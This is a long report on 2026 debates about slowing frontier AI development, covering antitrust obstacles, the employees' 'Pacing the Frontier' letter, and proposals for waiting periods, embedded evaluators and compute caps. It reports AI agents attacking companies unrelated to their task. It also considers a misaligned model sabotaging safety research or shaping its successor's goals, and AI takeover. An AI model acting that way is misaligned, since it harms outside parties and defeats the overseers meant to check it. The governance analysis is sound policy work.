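Geoffrey Irving thinks waiting for others to stop has become too dangerous. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now runs research at a nonprofit called Resolution. In June 2026 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow AI substantially. But he said the company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

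By August, Irving was arguing that it had become rational for a company to stop alone because others would then find it easier to follow, so he denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that this conclusion is not obvious and depends on how dangerous the situation is. An industry agreement or a law would be better, but either could take years.

The second table shows how the risk of losing control affects the decision to stop first. Suppose a company expects its rival to continue unless the company stops first. If the company continues, its expected payoff is −12. Stopping gives it 0 if the rival follows and −19 if the rival does not. Stopping first is better if the rival has more than a 37% chance of following. If the risk of losing control were 50% instead of 30%, a chance above 20% would be enough. But at a risk of 10%, the rival would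 gain by continuing alone, so the company would have no reason to expect it to follow.

That calculation assumes only the first superintelligence matters. In the discussion of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the author considers what happens if a later one could also cause a catastrophe. Each developer that continued would then add to the danger, and if the risk was high enough, a developer would do better to stop, regardless of what its rival did.

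In a June essay about AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic repeated its argument that a lone pause would help less careful rivals. It added that such a pause would change who was in the lead but would not create the wider public process needed to decide what to do next. The argument about rivals is strong if the company that pauses is much more careful than its rivals. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each company may believe this about itself and therefore continue.

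Irving also thinks we would lose less from a pause than many people fear. People are still learning to use existing models, and he expects the economic benefits of those models to keep growing for years even if nobody trains a new one. He accepts that more capable models would bring further benefits, but would rather have the time for safety research.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged every frontier AI company to agree on a slower pace by immediately joining a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and outsiders could check that they were following it. The companies would cooperate until safety progress had clearly overtaken the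 race to build more capable models. The legislators did not propose a speed limit or a penalty, and said the framework should not replace action by governments.

Nine days later Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress, which he distinguished from a halt. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed pacing within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they were only seeking rules that favoured them, or trying to influence the coming election.

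On 18 September, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that their complaint relied on the companies' own public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their objection to "collective restraint" as a substitute for "individual accountability". The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down by itself.

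American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by showing that they had a good reason. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way. Felstead thinks a court might also treat a joint pause as illegal *per se*, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

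Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm millions of people who never bought their products, but they might spend years in court before learning whether a judge agreed. If they lost, they could owe three times the damage they had caused.

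Conditional promises pose a particular legal problem. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk. To make a joint pause credible, companies would need firm commitments, notice of one another's decisions, inspections and penalties. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another's work.

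Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies were by October asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a ruse and suggests how to structure safety talks without an exemption.

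Antitrust experts were also mostly against an exemption when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked them in November. Several of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for restricting competition. Felstead prefers a law requiring every developer to stop at a stated capability threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But such a law would replace the conditional promise with a legal trigger, and he sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

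### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The economist Samuel Hammond suggests an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law that helps the American government prepare industry for emergencies. Section 708 allows competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defence that would normally break antitrust law, as the Mercatus Center explains. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

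Hammond proposes that AI companies form a consortium with a narrow exemption. They would share safety practices, report incidents and pay for an independent body to test their models and monitor how the companies use them internally. They would also enforce a procedure for coordinated delays, because Hammond fears that AI research will soon speed up so much that people have no time to study one model before the next arrives. The plan covers only American companies, and Hammond would deal with China after they had solved the problem among themselves.

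Companies need the government's approval to use section 708. The president has to find a possible threat to national defence and approve the agreement. The attorney general has to consult the head of the FTC and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A slowdown would therefore need approval from the administration that rejected the companies' request for an exemption. A later president could use the section without waiting for a new law, which makes it more practical than most of the alternatives.

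### A commitment or an impossible condition

A promise to stop if everyone else stops requires no sacrifice until that condition is met, and the definition of "everyone" varies widely among the four versions.

| Promise | Who else must act | What would then stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's demand, 2025 | All other major AI companies agree | Frontier development or, in his essay, releases |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Every company and country joins | AI development |
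| Researchers' pledge, May 2026 | N employees sign at each of seven companies | The signatories' work on more capable models, for K months |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow down or pause | Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause |

Hassabis's condition is close to impossible to meet at present. Trump has rejected international control of AI, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. But a pause may not need every country, since few have a company near the frontier. Anthropic's condition is easier to meet because it leaves out developers who are far behind, though someone would still have to decide when one of them had come close enough to be included.

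Anthropic's wording is also weaker because the company said "we expect that we would" slow down or pause, which is a prediction about itself more than a promise. Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* that Gary Marcus thought Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. His suspicion looked more reasonable in November, when Amodei rejected a pause partly because of AI's benefits, a reason that would still apply if every competitor stopped. According to the passage Lifland quotes, Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends on the danger, so Anthropic could stop without waiting for anyone else.

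The order of events can also make a promise empty. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can continue forever without breaking their word. The researchers' pledge avoids this because it takes effect once enough people have signed, so nobody has to stop first. Company heads could do the same by signing identical promises that begin on a fixed date once every company on a list has joined. They would need to define what must stop and who will check, and in the United States they would need legal protection before signing.

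A company that intends to keep its promise can start on some of this work now. Anthropic has offered to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors do, which would help those competitors find out whether it had really slowed down. A company could also publish the terms it would accept, or ask the government to begin the section 708 process. Without such steps, halt opponents can safely endorse a universal pause because they expect it will never happen. Even then, the endorsement helps halt advocates, because if governments later negotiate a pause that meets the stated condition, a company that opposes it will have to explain why it changed its mind.

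## The 2026 letter asking for the ability to slow down

In the summer of 2026, employees of competing AI companies asked for the ability to slow AI development. They left open whether anyone should use it, so people on both sides of the argument over a halt could sign the request. Anthropic had proposed something similar on 4 June.

### Anthropic's proposal in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, used internal records to argue that AI was taking over the work of building AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. The model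 it tested in May 2025 made the program about three times faster, and the one it tested in April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

The evidence on research judgment was more mixed. Favaro and Clark examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But when the researcher had made a good decision, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark concluded that AI could not yet build its own successor, but might do so before most institutions were ready.

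Favaro and Clark therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms and check on one another. They acknowledged that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that governments took decades to build comparable inspection systems for weapons. A credible pause would also need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. They did not suggest any rules, but promised research and discussions with policymakers and other companies.

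Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A warning that its product may soon be powerful enough to build its own successors could help a company attract investors. But those investors would be paying for growth that a pause would interrupt.

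### What the letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Employees organised it with help from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

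The signatories give their reasons before making a one-sentence request. They write that AI could create a much better future but might not. They warn that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", they write, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

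The letter is addressed to the U.S. government. The signatories don't ask their own employers to do anything or make any commitments themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

The letter's signatories want the government to "support an international effort", which could mean leading, joining or paying for one. They do not name any other country. Dean Ball, who had argued against a ban on superintelligence before he joined OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

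The effort would develop "technical and governance tools", a phrase broad enough to cover both MIRI's off switch and a shared auditor for three American companies.

These tools would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This limits the request to AI that helps build AI, so a company that sells medical software has little reason to worry about it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was not sure that automated research was the right thing to slow, or the only thing. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed the letter but wrote that people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI development meant.

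The signatories also say their request builds on existing work to monitor frontier model releases. By July the Trump administration was doing more than monitoring. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the signatories mentioned the monitoring work so that the White House would see their request as a continuation of its own policy. But delaying a release does not stop AI research inside the company, which the signatories consider the source of the danger.

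The letter does not name a trigger, a speed limit, a judge, a deadline for building the tools or a condition for returning to full speed. Clark signed it less than two months after co-writing a list of the decisions that a credible pause requires, so the organisers probably did not overlook these details. The policy researcher Tim Fist noted that the letter also lacked the evidence lawmakers would want to see. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought that including either the evidence or a list of measures would have been a serious mistake.

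### Who signed and who did not

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first evening, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 267 of them signed anonymously. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a total of 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026), and by mid-September the total had reached 1,386.

| Employer | Signatories on the first evening | Share of the list | Estimated share of staff |
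|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The estimates in the last column come from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask used slightly later signature counts and took workforce sizes from LinkedIn. The estimates are rough and cover recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. About 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed. Some of the others may never have seen the letter, so not signing does not show that they opposed it.

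Senior researchers were much more likely to sign. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed after the first day. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was missing. Altman, Hassabis and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, are also not among the leading names. The first evening's list includes no employees of Chinese developers, although an international effort to slow AI would depend heavily on China.

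The letter competed for attention with a 24 July letter in which 25 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. More than 270 had signed that letter by 3 August, according to Scott (2026), who argued that the two letters seem contradictory but point towards the same future. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out, Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments (Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

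OpenAI supported both letters. Wanting downloadable models today is compatible with wanting a way to slow AI later, but each powerful model released for download could make a later slowdown harder to enforce.

### Why people with opposite aims could sign

Mowshowitz credits three choices of wording. The signatories ask for preparation rather than action. They write "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", the words earlier campaigners used. They also do not specify how bad the worst outcome could be, so people who think human extinction is far-fetched can sign alongside people who expect it.

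The signatories' comments on the website and elsewhere show that their views differed widely. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and hoped that people would share the galaxy with many superintelligences. McCoy also promised followers who want faster progress to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development".

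McCoy and Carroll could agree because they both thought governments need time to prepare. McCoy also liked that the letter asked the government for something companies could not do by themselves.

Other signers disagreed about whether the danger had already arrived. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind also signed, and two months later endorsed Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

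Some signatories worried about the tools for slowing AI development. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and warned that a badly designed version could do more harm than good. Danny Sawyer of Google had the same fear, but he signed because he wanted governments to study and plan pacing first if they were going to try it anyway.

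Sawyer's reasoning could persuade many opponents of a halt, but its strength depends on how likely governments are to try to slow AI. Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will slow AI without preparing, and that preparation would raise the chance to 60%. The opponent should then want the tools built only if a well-planned slowdown would do less than a third as much harm as an improvised one. For someone who thinks a slowdown is almost certain, any improvement in planning is worthwhile.

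Only 70 people had left public comments by the first evening, so it is unclear how many signatories held each view. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and that they did not want a pause. But an OpenAI employee known as Roon posted that he would press a magic button for a global slowdown that day, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

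Some news coverage dropped the distinction between preparing to slow down and actually slowing down. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that senior staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Anyone who signed because the letter did not ask for a slowdown could fairly object to that headline.

### Nate Soares's criticism

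Nate Soares of MIRI assessed the letter clause by clause in a response that Mowshowitz reprints. He objected that the opening barely hints at the danger. He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20%, and others at more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, it would be closed at once, and they would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes the bridge might offer.

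Soares also disliked the three reasons the signatories give for buying time. The first is to "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models that sometimes break into other companies' computers, while many signatories were thinking of machines that could replace humanity. The other two reasons are to develop security measures and to strengthen oversight, and he thought neither would hold back a superintelligence that was improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

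Mowshowitz liked that sentence better too, but believed that many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". He thought the organisers had been vague about the risks on purpose and were right to be. He also expected security and oversight to help somewhat, even if they could not solve the problem alone.

Soares praised the letter's passage on automated research and its admission that society might need to buy time. He called the request itself "pretty decent" apart from the word "pace". He was glad the statement existed and grateful to its organisers, though he considered it "a far cry from real candor".

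His complaint resembles the one Leahy and Alfour made in 2023, when they accused safety researchers of publicly asking for less than they believed necessary. It has less force here because signatories could add their own comments, and some were very candid. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than humans, and that trying to build it is "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". But a politician who read only the letter would not have seen these comments.

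Other people worried about superintelligence were more enthusiastic. The AI researcher David Krueger called the letter a wake-up call, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became much more optimistic that people would choose a safer course. Mowshowitz and The AI Daily Brief both collected reactions, but neither quoted PauseAI, Yudkowsky or ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence.

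### Why critics rejected it

The most common objection was that the signatories could simply stop. The AI Daily Brief lists a post in which Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for asking the government to stop work they were doing themselves. Samira Khan accused them of signalling moral superiority without taking action.

The letter only partly answers this. One engineer who resigns changes little, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. But the signatories included people who run these companies. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that they had the standing to propose a date, draft criteria or assemble a coalition, and concluded that the letter "just reads as not serious". It also expected the public to interpret "competitive pressure" as unwillingness to give up money that others were still making.

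A second group of critics saw the letter as an attempt by the leading companies to have the government hold back the competitors behind them. The policy analyst Adam Thierer thought it outrageous that America's two leading AI companies wanted the government to promote limits on the whole sector. He described the plan as a call for a global AI gatekeeper and argued that it would leave America more vulnerable without restraining China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The day before the letter appeared, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism".

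The signatories asked for tools and neither named nor ruled out a gatekeeper, so Thierer was objecting to something they had not explicitly proposed. Mowshowitz reported that many critics responded to any such preparation with cries of "international tyranny". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines shared part of that fear, because he thought many proposals for a pause would put AI under the control of a few people. He signed anyway because he thought a system invented during a crisis would surely be a bad one.

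Two days after the letter came out, Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google who had signed it, replied to its critics in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He had signed because he agreed with the text, and he believed that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that people looked for hidden motives, such as hype or regulatory capture, partly because they would find it disturbing to believe that the signatories meant what they wrote.

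He argued that China has as much interest as America in keeping AI under control. Leading Chinese companies publish their models, he said, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. He thought this made it easier for Americans to trust the Chinese than the reverse. He also asked those who want to win the AI race what the finish line was, and suggested that it might be universal unemployment.

O'Callahan's reply to the charge of hype is reasonable, but sincere people can still support rules that favour their employers. Whether limits on pace would protect the leading companies depends on how the limits are designed. Limiting only the most advanced models would help smaller competitors catch up, while requiring expensive inspections for everyone would hurt those competitors most. His argument about published models is weaker, because a company or government could keep publishing some models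 while secretly training a more dangerous one.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's article doubted that the letter would work even if its critics were wrong. The commenter argued that employees have power over their managers, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023, but much less over a government that does not want to share control of a military technology. The physicists who opposed nuclear weapons, for example, had little influence. Trump's speech to the United Nations that September supported this view. Another commenter, who sometimes advises policymakers, found such letters very useful because they make it easier for officials to justify acting.

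### A capability without a rule for using it

The signatories agreed that somebody should build the ability to slow down, but they might not all accept the same version of it. An indefinite ban like the one Carroll mentioned would need inspectors in China and a record of most of the world's AI chips. A few months' delay among American companies would need far less, perhaps only evaluators inside each company and an exemption from competition law. Achiam hoped that any tools would not be "expansive or excessive", so he might oppose the stronger system that Carroll's ban would require.

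They also had different ideas about where to start. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted American companies to disclose more about their training runs and internal use of AI, so that the public could take part in decisions about pace. Song wanted any limits to follow from measured risks. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, wanted oversight to cover private models as well as public ones, because otherwise the most advanced AI might end up with a select few.

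Even a finished set of tools would not provide a way to decide when to slow down. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. The same month, Amodei called for progress to slow immediately. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, had signed the letter on the understanding that the United States would keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. All three could support the letter because it does not commit anyone to a view on whether it is time to slow down.

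The government could satisfy the request just as easily by paying for a few research projects on inspecting data centres and inviting some allies to take part. It could then say it was supporting an international effort to develop the tools, and the signatories would find it hard to prove otherwise because the request has no deadline or list of what to build.

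## Waiting periods and other limits on the speed of AI research

In September and November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published two essays on how companies and governments might address what *Pacing the Frontier* had left open. He rejects a halt but wants progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. His most specific proposal is a waiting period, a required delay before a company may use a new model to help build later ones.

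### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

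Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Nora Belrose had made a similar objection to the 2023 pause. Amodei believes the objection no longer applies, because researchers can learn a lot from current models. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

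Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The first is to embed evaluators from an outside organisation, such as METR, inside a company. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for anyone else.

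Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need government support for some of this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. A shared system of testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. But he argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other.

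Until China agrees, democracies can slow down by no more than the American lead. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. He therefore accepts that competition with China is a reason to reject a long pause, but not a short slowdown.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible five-part American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland quotes much of the detail.

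1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model would have a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.
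5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above certain capability thresholds, nobody could train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, except that a company would no longer judge its own models. Amodei wants the government to be able to block public releases and internal use, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give this power to the government than trust the companies.

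Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He opposes weakening in any way companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These positions make it harder to dismiss the plan as a trade in which companies accept a weak federal law to escape stronger ones.

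Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Reuters contrasted this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and interpreted the difference as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the period over time.

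Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, not a response to any incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if safety and security were still unsatisfactory in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

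### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement speeds up when each new model helps researchers build the next one faster. During a waiting period, researchers have to keep using an older, slower model.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model with the help of model 1, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The company starts using model 1 on day 0 and finishes model 2 on day 120. Without a waiting period, it switches to model 2 at once and finishes model 3 in 60 days, on day 180. With a 60-day waiting period, it keeps using model 1 for those 60 days and completes half the work on model 3. It then switches to model 2 and does the other half in 30 days, finishing on day 210.

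| Day on which the company finishes | No waiting period | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Model 3 | 180 | 187 | 210 | 225 |
| Model 4 | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 |
| Model 5 | 225 | 246 | 300 | 330 |

The delay grows because the company must wait again after each model. By model 5, a 60-day waiting period has delayed it by 75 days. The example exaggerates how fast AI could improve because it ignores chip shortages and experiments that take a fixed time, but delays would also accumulate if progress were slower.

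The delay also depends on how much each model speeds up research. If a new model made research only 10% faster, a 60-day waiting period would delay the next model by about five days. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the employees' letter, points out that people who doubt rapid self-improvement may therefore accept such a rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. People who fear rapid self-improvement would expect the rule to have a large effect when they most want one.

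The company could use the waiting period to study a model before it influences its successor. This matters if a misaligned model might sabotage safety research or train the next model to share its goals. The company might also release a model publicly before using it for its own research, so that outsiders could learn what it can do. But unless the rule also covered use outside the company, competitors could use the released model for their own research while its developer had to wait.

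A company could evade Amodei's waiting period because it covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. The company could make ten small improvements, argue that none was significant, and use each one immediately. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the best one the company had been allowed to use, rather than with the version just before it.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. A model that writes code to filter training data may be building its successor, unlike one that writes code for a customer website. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions with practice. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

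A company could secretly run a new model on chips that the auditors did not monitor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that even a waiting period requires a verified account of how the company uses its computing power. Evaluators embedded in the company would need access to those records.

### How much time the proposals would gain

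The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. Lifland reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day period applied throughout the coming acceleration, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

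These are median results with wide uncertainty. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only significantly better models would probably gain less time. If only Anthropic waited, a competitor could still reach either milestone without delay.

By the same method, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research and development, so its researchers could keep improving their methods and use the results when training began in January. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay that reduces one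 company's lead may do little to slow AI as a whole.

Lifland still welcomes the 14-day trial, partly because Anthropic will gain practice in running a waiting period, but he wants a longer one. In August his organisation suggested that companies use only models they had finished training at least nine months earlier. At the extreme, a government could forbid companies to use any AI for AI research.

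### Caps on computing power for research

A government could instead limit how much computing power a company spends on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, classify each one, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

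They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a burst of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's halt.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers evidence for this approach. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more chips, and that after allowing for this, AI's share falls below half. He uses a simple formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

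speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. According to the formula, a company that cut its research compute from 64% of its chips to 15%, with the same labour, would make progress at about 52% of its former speed. Its researchers would have to become about 3.3 times as productive to make up the difference. AI might eventually make them that productive, but using AI for research also takes computing power, which the cap would limit too.

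If a cap limits a company to using 15% of its chips for capability research, the company could double that research by doubling its total number of chips. Officials could prevent this by setting the cap as a fixed amount. A member of the AI Futures Project suggested one version, which would limit the compute a company uses for AI research to 10% of the total compute it has at the end of 2026.

The hardest part is separating safety research from capability research, because the same experiment can contribute to both. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable towards the cap, even if it also makes them safer. In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a rule that depends less on this distinction, under which companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose results they published. A company could disguise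 capability research as safety research, but it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results for free. Companies could keep some secrets, such as a model's design, and the 25% requirement would be set at about 5% until auditors had tested the arrangement.

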